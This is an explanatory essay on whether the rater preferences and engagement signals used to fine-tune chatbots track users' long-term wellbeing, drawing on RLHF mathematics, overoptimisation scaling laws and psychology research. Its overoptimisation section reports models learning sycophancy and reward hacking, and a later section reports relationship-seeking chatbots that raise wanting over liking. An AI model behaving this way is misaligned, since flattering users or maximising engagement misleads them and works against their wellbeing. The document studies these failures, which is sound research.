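# Rater Judgments and User Wellbeing as Targets for Preference-Based Fine-Tuning

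## What is a model trained on preferences trained to maximise?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments about which responses are better. A chatbot starts out as a network that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues, but this skill alone does not make it answer questions helpfully, or even answer them at all. Developers therefore train it further, in rounds known together as post-training. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, one of the best-known rounds has relied on people comparing responses. They usually do so within moments of reading the responses, before anyone has acted on the advice. Users now ask chatbots about illness, marriage and money, and how well such quick judgments track the way users' lives go afterwards is an open question.

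### From choices to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first teach a model to follow instructions by showing it example answers. They then collect human comparisons of responses and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training procedure became the template, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third.

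Suppose a user asks a model whether they should leave their job to open a bakery. The model produces two responses. Response A praises the user's courage and suggests names for the shop. Response B asks how many months of rent the user could cover with no income. A rater reads both and clicks on the one they think is better. The rater is often an annotator, who is paid to judge responses to other people's questions, and sometimes the user. Developers ask for a comparison because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The click records only which response the rater liked more, so the chosen response may still be bad, and both may be wrong.

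After many thousands of clicks, the developer fits the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so a less probable choice shifts the scores more.

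Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so the scale has no zero point below which a response counts as bad for the user. The size of a difference reflects how consistently raters choose one response over the other, not how much is at stake. If 95 raters in 100 mildly prefer a warmer tone, the gap in scores is 2.9, compared with 0.4 if 60 in 100 prefer the response that would have kept the user out of debt.

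Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer a response, as Anthropic did with an eight-point scale for early versions of Claude. But Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, reports that almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. According to the lecture, a single number ends up combining helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the annotator's culture and any influence the interface had on their choice.

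### Training against the score

In the last step the language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With no restraint, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities separate. The quantity that training maximises is then

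average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work. The best possible model gives each response y the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

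The number β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. A large β keeps the trained model close to where it began, while a small β means that even a slight advantage in score can outweigh the starting probabilities. In the bakery example, suppose the starting model gives response A 20% of the time and response B 80% of the time, and raters favour A by 73 to 27. The trained model then gives A 40% of the time with β at 1, 65% with β at 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. So a real disagreement among raters can turn into almost uniform behaviour, and a user who would have sided with the 27 will almost always get response A.

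Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express a response's reward in terms of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula lets a developer train the language model directly on the raters' choices.

In RLHF, the reward usually applies to a whole response, and the interaction ends there. As Lambert explains, the next prompt comes from a dataset, not from the user's reply. Researchers can model longer conversations, but the objective in the common version has no term for the user's next message or for how the user fares over the following year. Whether the bakery fails affects training only to the extent that a rater guessed at it while reading.

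### Overoptimisation

A reward model is an estimate of what raters prefer, and training a model hard against that estimate tends to exploit its errors. Overoptimisation is training so hard on an imperfect measure that the measure rises while the thing it stands for falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised model becomes better at scoring well even on new prompts, but its higher scores no longer reflect progress towards the goal. Typical results include long-winded, confident-sounding answers and sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant.

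Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human labels would have cost too much in the quantities they needed. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold model's score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

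The curves followed simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. When optimisation consisted of drawing n responses and keeping the one that the proxy ranked highest, the gold score followed d(a − bd), a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score achievable at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

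Part of the shortfall comes from random noise. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random error, then picking responses with high proxy scores partly means picking responses whose error happens to be high. When the error's variance is a quarter of the gold score's, 80% of the apparent gain is real. This noise would slow the rise in the gold score but could not make the score fall, so the decline that Gao and colleagues observed must have a further cause, such as errors that get worse once responses stop resembling the ones that raters compared.

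According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), how far a developer can safely optimise against a reward model depends on the number of comparisons used to train it. The paper proves, for a simplified model of the problem, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Its experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the predicted dependence on M. Over that 500-fold increase in comparisons, the square root of log M rises by only about 40%.

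Dropping the reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted results from DPO and related methods with the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

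All of these experiments treat the judge's verdict as the truth and measure how far training drifts from it. The judge is a gold reward model in some and GPT-4 in the DPO study. More comparisons reduce this drift, but they don't address a possible gap between the judge's verdict and what later happens to the user. If raters like response A for its warmth, a million more comparisons will measure that preference more precisely without showing how the response affects the user later.

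### The signals a developer can collect

The size of that second gap should depend on who does the judging and what they can know at the time. Developers can choose from roughly five kinds of signal.

| Signal | Who gives it | When | What that person can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator judgment | A person paid to compare responses, usually to someone else's question | Just after reading | The conversation and the developer's instructions; little about the user's situation, nothing about the outcome |
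| User feedback | The user, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or a choice between two responses | During the conversation or just after it | Their own situation and aims, and how the response struck them; not yet how the advice turns out |
| Engagement | The user, without meaning to, through session length, number of messages and return visits | Throughout use | Why they stayed or left, which the developer's logs do not record |
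| Delayed rating | The user, when someone asks again | After acting on the response and seeing the result | What happened; not what a different response would have led to |
| Wellbeing measure | The user, in a survey or diary | At intervals over weeks, months or years | How they feel or how their life is going; not which conversation, if any, made the difference |

Annotator judgments and thumbs-up clicks are both momentary ratings, but they go wrong for different reasons. The annotator has pages of guidance but doesn't know whether the would-be baker has savings, while the user knows about the savings but has no guidance and may badly want to hear a yes. Lambert lists it as an open question whether labels from paid workers carry over to the people who end up using the model. He estimates that one human comparison costs a developer a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes above ten, while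 the developer collects users' clicks for free.

Engagement is the hardest of the five to interpret. A long session could mean the user found the conversation absorbing or could not get a clear answer. Lambert's textbook also mentions subtler signals, such as asking for a new response, closing the tab or typing something angry.

A signal can shape a chatbot without being used as a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a candidate model on a small number of users before release, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a developer uses results like these to choose which candidate to release to everyone, it is selecting for them, much as if it had picked the best of n responses.

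### What wellbeing measures measure

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and the questionnaires that psychologists and economists use do not all measure the same thing.

Experienced wellbeing is how a person feels from moment to moment, added up or averaged over time. Researchers measure it by prompting people on their phones at random points in the day and asking how happy, anxious or tired they feel right then. In a cheaper method, people recall the previous day episode by episode and rate how each one felt.

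Life satisfaction is a person's reported overall judgment of their own life. A survey may measure it with a single question answered from 0 to 10. On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a standard instrument, respondents rate their agreement with each of five statements from 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35.

Scales of flourishing are broader. Besides happiness, they usually measure meaning and relationships, and often health or a sense of competence. The result may be a single total or a separate score for each area. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly broad conception, dividing wellbeing into four facets: cognitive (learning, reflection, critical thinking), social, affective, and identity and agency.

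Whether advice appears to have helped can depend on how a developer measures wellbeing. Someone who opened the bakery and now gets up at four every morning might report a lot of tiredness and worry during the day, but also high satisfaction with life and a stronger sense of purpose than before. A developer who tracked only momentary feelings would conclude that response A had done harm, while one who asked about life satisfaction would conclude that it had helped.

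### Ratings among other rewards

Chatbots built in 2025 or 2026 are trained on more than human ratings. OpenAI describes combining several weighted reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written specification, and whether users like them. In mathematics and programming, software can check the model's answer or run its code, and developers reward the model for passing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, got much of its training this way, and its final stage combined automatically checked problems with reward models for general preferences.

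A developer can also replace a rater's choice with a language model's, by giving the model two responses and a written principle to judge them by. Each choice costs less than a cent. A developer can also have a model write a checklist for each prompt, called a rubric, and grade responses against it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgments are consistent but carry systematic biases into the trained model.

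Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions, but human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training", according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations whose lead authors work at Anthropic. The newer rewards work best on tasks where wellbeing is least at issue, such as proofs, which software can check. No program can check whether someone should leave their job, so training on personal questions relies on ratings, principles and rubrics. A model that applies a principle to the bakery conversation reads the same text as the annotator did, before the conversation has had any consequences. Denton and colleagues similarly observe that methods based on principles depend less on ratings but still mostly assess single outputs and leave out long-term effects.

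Denton and colleagues call the general problem alignment myopia, where "alignment" is the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. The term means focusing narrowly on immediate preferences and paying too little attention to what follows later. They argue that current methods rest on the consequential assumption that users' preferences at the time of a conversation are "a reliable proxy for what will benefit them and society over time".

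## Do people choose and rate highly what makes their lives go better?

The assumption that people's preferences reveal what will benefit them long predates chatbots. For most of the twentieth century, economists inferred how much people valued an outcome from their choices. They doubted that anyone could measure feelings, and they expected rational people who wanted to feel good to choose what would make them feel good. Psychologists and some economists have since tested that expectation by recording how people feel during experiences and comparing those records with what people remember, predict and choose.

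### Two meanings of utility

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility from experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, which can be inferred from what people pick or would pay. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain of the outcome itself, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in 1789. The paper gives the example of a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock every time and is equally willing to use either toaster the next morning, so they have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

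The calculation of experienced utility starts from instant utility, u(t), which is how good or bad a person feels at moment t, with zero for a neutral feeling. Researchers measure it by asking people for reports while the experience is going on. An experience that runs from time 0 to time T then has a total utility of

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

This is the area under the curve of momentary feeling, so an hour at +2 counts as much as two hours at +1. Kahneman and colleagues derived the approach from three axioms. Adding a neutral stretch of time leaves the total unchanged. Improving how someone feels at any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one stretch with a better one always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it (separability). Together, these axioms imply that total utility is the integral of some rescaling of the reports. If equal steps on the reporting scale also represent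 equal differences in feeling, the reports need no rescaling and the formula above applies.

The order of events has no effect on the total. A decade that starts badly and keeps improving scores the same as one that runs the other way, if both have the same number of hours at each level of happiness, yet many people would much rather live through the first. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, argues that separability and the neutral treatment of time both face philosophical problems. Kahneman and colleagues apply the formula only where someone has already judged that feelings are a relevant standard for the outcome. That condition is only partly met for the user from the previous section who wants to leave a job and open a bakery, since they may also care about independence or about making something with their hands.

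### Memory and experience

People usually decide whether to repeat an experience based on how they remember it. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested how badly those memories can mislead people. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed it to about 15°C without telling them. Most students found the warmer water less unpleasant, but still unpleasant. Half the students did the longer trial first. Throughout both trials, they used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14.

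The experimenters then asked the students which trial they would like to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. In a second run without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, which holds that people rate a past experience close to the average of its most intense moment and its last moment. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell as the water warmed, the mean rating was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also roughly the peak, the rule predicts a remembered discomfort of 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one. Yet the extra 30 seconds added roughly 190 point-seconds of discomfort, measured by the area under the curve. Seventeen of these students chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief.

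The students also showed duration neglect, meaning that the length of an experience has little effect on how people rate it afterwards. Most of them correctly identified the longer trial but did not use this information when choosing. Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the longer trial a mistake, because they doubt that any student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. In related unpublished work, people choosing directly between written records of a long and a short trial almost always picked the shorter one, and most went wrong only when they judged the records one at a time.

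Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that was often painful at the time. Patients at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. As Kahneman and colleagues recount, the patients' later ratings correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. Redelmeier and Kahneman then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination, which was uncomfortable but for many patients less painful than what came just before. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, by about half a point on a ten-point scale, according to Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman's full 2003 report. They were also slightly more likely to return for another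 colonoscopy in later years. The extra minute added to their total discomfort but may still have been good for their health, which a sum of their momentary feelings that day doesn't measure.

The peak-end rule predicts people's ratings well, but the evidence that people actually use it is weaker. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's later ratings. But the average of all the moments predicted the ratings about equally well. An experience with a bad peak and a bad ending usually has a bad average too, so most studies can't show whether people rely on those two moments or on all of them. The cold-water study is more informative because it made the ending less painful while adding to the total pain.

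The rule also seems to have limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a study of hospital outpatients, describes earlier research in which the rule's predictive power weakened over time, at some point between three and seven weeks. It also cites surveys of three national samples in which people's ratings of a whole day followed their average feeling that day, and the end of the day hardly mattered. In Back (2025), the size of the effects depended on whether the wellbeing question was global or specific.

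The evidence for duration neglect looks stronger, since Alaybek and colleagues found that the length of an experience had essentially no effect on how people rated it. Rating by the average moment would not correct this, because a pleasant two-hour conversation would get the same score as an equally pleasant ten-minute one, even if the person had wanted the other 110 minutes for something else.

### Forecast and outcome

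Someone who has never run a bakery has to predict how it would feel. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and the best-known research on it comes from Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues. In a 1998 paper, they asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or being refused tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference for about five years. But among people who had been through the decision at the same university within the past five years, those who were refused were not reliably less happy than those who succeeded. The predictions and the outcomes came from different people, which weakens the comparison. The paper also reported overestimates among voters, and in that case the researchers questioned the same people before and after an election, including some whose candidate lost.

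People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings, an error Gilbert and Wilson came to call the impact bias. They attribute it partly to people's failure to foresee how well they will come to terms with a bad outcome, and partly to a tendency to focus on the event alone and forget that the rest of life will carry on.

Linda Levine and three colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the bias came from how researchers worded their questions. In a typical study, researchers asked people how they would feel if an event happened, then afterwards asked how they felt in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues had people predict and later report both their feelings about an event and their feelings in general. The event was an election result in one study and an exam grade in another. Participants predicted their feelings about the event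 accurately. They overestimated only when the later question left the event out, and most had understood the original question to be about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the critique had overlooked or misclassified studies that supported the bias.

Even if Levine and colleagues are right, a user might correctly predict how bitter they would feel whenever they thought about a failed bakery, yet have little idea how often they would think about it. This matters because most of a person's experienced wellbeing comes from ordinary hours when nobody is asking them about the event.

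People can also be too pessimistic about what will make them feel better. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) suggests that people may avoid chatbot companions because they underestimate how much relief a conversation would bring. The paper cites research in which participants were reluctant to have deep conversations with people they hardly knew, but felt happier and more connected afterwards than they had expected. A rater with this misconception would mark down a response that encouraged a shy user to talk to a neighbour, even if the advice would have worked.

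### Desire and pleasure

People can also pursue something that gives them little pleasure. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist, studied this in rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In experiments published in 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy almost all the dopamine in parts of the rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they reacted to sugar in their mouths as positively as other rats. Berridge and colleagues later found that mutant mice with unusually high dopamine ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward than normal mice but showed no more pleasure in eating it.

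Berridge calls the drive to seek something "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking", and argues that they depend on partly separate brain systems. The two usually rise and fall together. He and Robinson theorize that in addiction, repeated drug use increases wanting without increasing liking.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for a similar split among chatbot users. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a language model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation. To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations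 ended.

Sadness at parting rose over the month in every group, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions, even as participants came to rate those versions as less engaging. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That is fewer than the 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, since about 68% of participants showed rising wanting and 41% showed falling liking. The random assignment gives better evidence, and it showed that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the combination.

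Sadness at parting also differs from the wanting that Berridge measured, which animals showed by moving towards a reward. The participants' sadness rose mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access to the model.

### How often choices and predictions agree

The experiments described so far were mostly designed to find failures, so they don't show how common failures are. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people in the United States a series of imaginary decisions, and asked which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed 6. On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

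In answers from Cornell University students, the agreement varied a good deal from one decision to another. The table leaves out students who expected both options to make them equally happy.

| Option A | Option B | Chose the option they thought happier | Thought A happier, chose B | Thought B happier, chose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Flying home to family for a holiday | Saving the airfare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
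| More sleep | More income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| More sociable college | More selective college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion | A practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The exceptions were mostly in one direction. In all seven decisions that set money against something else, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier. Expected wellbeing was still by far the best single predictor of choice. Of the other considerations the researchers asked about, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status helped most to explain choices. The students' choices and predictions diverged most in the last row of the table, which is similar to the bakery question.

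These choices were imaginary, but the same four economists studied real ones in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), which surveyed 561 students at 23 American medical schools. The students had just submitted their rankings of residencies, the hospital training posts where they would spend the next three to seven years. They had thought about the decision for months and had plenty of advice, and the matching system gave them almost no reason to misreport their preferences. The researchers asked each student to rank their top four residencies again, this time by how happy or satisfied they expected to be, and to rate every residency on nine features such as prestige, location and stress.

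Students gave more weight to a residency's prestige and to how well it suited their partner in their choice rankings than in their happiness rankings. They gave less weight to social life and to whether life would seem worthwhile during the training. Their life satisfaction rankings were closer to their choices than their happiness rankings were. When the researchers compared residencies two at a time, however, the one a student ranked higher by choice was often also the one ranked higher by expected wellbeing.

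The medical students who gave weight to a partner's prospects were not clearly mistaken. They knowingly made a trade-off, which counts against their wellbeing only if wellbeing consists of their own happiness. Both studies also compare choices with predictions rather than with what happened later. If someone chooses a bakery because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, their choice matches their predicted wellbeing, but they are still worse off. The 83% is therefore evidence that people mostly aim at their own wellbeing, while the research on forecasting is about how often they misjudge what will improve it.

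### Ratings at the end of a conversation

Applying these findings to chatbot ratings is mostly inference. The gap between memory and experience probably matters little when a rater compares two single responses on a screen, because the rater can reread both. This resembles the case of the written pain records, where direct comparison kept people from making the error. Rating a whole conversation depends more on memory. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), a paper on testing dialogue systems, uses older psychology to predict that the beginning and end of a conversation will count for more than the middle, and the end especially if people rate the conversation immediately afterward.

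Two studies of chatbot conversations bear on this prediction, but neither settles it. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people held three five-minute conversations on assigned topics and reported how happy they felt after each. The emotional tone of the user's first and last messages predicted happiness better than the tone of the messages in between. But users wrote the first message before the chatbot had replied, so its link to happiness probably reflects the assigned topic. The study also measured happiness, not ratings of the chatbot.

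In *SENSE-7* (2025), participants in 695 conversations rated the chatbot's empathy turn by turn and then overall. Overall ratings were more than a standard deviation lower in conversations with at least one "poor" turn. A single bad moment may well weigh heavily, as the peak-end rule suggests, but a poor turn would lower the overall rating even if all turns counted equally, and strict raters would tend to give low marks on both measures. If endings also carry extra weight, as the same rule predicts, a model trained on ratings of whole conversations could raise its score by ending with a compliment.

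Rating advice well is probably harder than the tasks in studies of affective forecasting, so the gap between forecast and outcome is likely to do more harm. Those studies usually name an event and test whether people can predict their feelings about it. Someone rating advice has to predict the event as well. A user who asked about opening a bakery, for example, could remember the whole conversation and still not know whether the bakery will last a year. An annotator has to make that prediction for a stranger.

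Kirk and colleagues tested whether ratings after one conversation predict ratings a month later. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, partly because ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen. A developer relying on the first day's ratings would have preferred the same versions but greatly overestimated their advantage. The wording of the question mattered more than the timing. When the researchers asked how helpful the model was, rather than how engaging, the two kinds of version scored about the same throughout the month.

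All of these ratings measure liking. Return visits are more likely to reflect wanting, so a developer who selected models by return visits could favour one that people used more but enjoyed less.

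## When does more engagement mean less benefit to the user?

Engagement can rise while the user benefits less, even though people tend to leave when they get bored. That tendency makes engagement look like good evidence of what users value, and it is also very easy for developers to record. Social media companies have ranked posts by predicted engagement for years, so most research on the effects concerns feeds rather than chatbots. A simple model of someone scrolling through a feed shows how engagement and benefit can move in opposite directions.

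### Two selves in one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

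The model treats a person scrolling through a feed as two selves. An impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if that item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and Kleinberg and colleagues take its preferences to be the user's real ones. The model has four quantities:

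- p is the chance that the impulsive self carries the user on to the next item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.

While the reflective self wants more, each item is worth v − W more than the alternative. This phase ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to the reflective self, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. The expected utility of a visit is therefore

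(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this is negative, the reflective self stays away, so utility never falls below zero. For a user who does take part, the average session length is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8. If nothing in the feed appeals to the impulsive self, p is 0, the average session lasts 5 items and the user's utility is 5. At p = 0.5, sessions grow to 6 items and utility falls to 4. At p = 5/6, sessions last 10 items and utility is zero, and any further increase makes the user quit the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever p is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. The company would see engagement rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

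### What session lengths can't show

Sessions also get longer when q rises, because the content stays interesting for longer. The table compares the two kinds of change, with v still at 2 and W at 1.

| Content | q | p | Average session | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
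| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for much longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If a company's average session doubles from 5 items to 10, its users' benefit could have doubled or fallen to zero. The formula for session length doesn't include v, the value of each item. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.5, raising v from 2 to 3 would more than double the user's utility, from 4 to 9, without changing session length.

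More detailed records of session lengths would not solve the problem, because swapping the values of p and q leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged, as long as the user still takes part. For example, when v is 3, sessions average 14 items whether q is 0.9 and p is 0.8 or q is 0.8 and p is 0.9, but utility is 16 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The company in the model goes wrong even though it wants only to maximise its users' utility, because it observes how long they stay but not how much they benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-sorted the feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it learned from the same behaviour.

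More impulsive appeal can be good for users, since content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 that p rises. Starting from the first row of the table, utility rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions average nearly 14 items. A company maximising engagement would help its users at first, but would keep raising p far past the level that was best for them.

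The model assumes that users know roughly what a visit is worth to them. Without that assumption, utility could fall below zero, and people could keep returning to an app that made them worse off. Experiments that get people to use social media less can test whether this happens.

### Using social media less

In March 2026 a US court found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, but the decision did not determine how much of ordinary people's use is unwanted. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 to measure this (*Digital addiction*, 2026). About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

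The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants a tool to set their own daily time limits. Although they weren't paid to use the tool, 89% did, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who could easily stop when they wanted to would have had little reason to pay for it.

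Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. An app can still be worth having when almost a third of its use is unwanted. In the worked example above, if 31% of the session came after the reflective self wanted to stop, the user's utility would be about 2.8 instead of 5. The researchers estimated the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of what Americans gain from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

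Using the apps less improved wellbeing only slightly. The payments raised an overall wellbeing index by 0.09 standard deviations. The time limits raised it by 0.04, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Participants mainly reported that they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not clearly change. In an earlier experiment that Allcott and colleagues cite for comparison, leaving Facebook for four weeks also improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations.

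*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, which found even smaller effects. Before the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a random 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. Everyone then reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

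A gain of 0.06 standard deviations would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. The average psychological intervention in a meta-analysis that the paper cites had an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. But participants spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other phone apps, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen if people put their phones away.

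Even small gains are hard to explain if people use an app only when it benefits them. Some users may misjudge how the apps affect them. Others may get something from the apps that a question about mood doesn't capture, such as news of their friends. People may also be better off if everyone left an app but worse off if they left alone.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this last possibility in 2023 with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the app. The averages were $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic measure, the apps were worth that much to the students.

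The researchers then asked about a plan in which all participating students at the university, including the respondent, would deactivate together. The average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something. The students' answers could affect what they were actually paid, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

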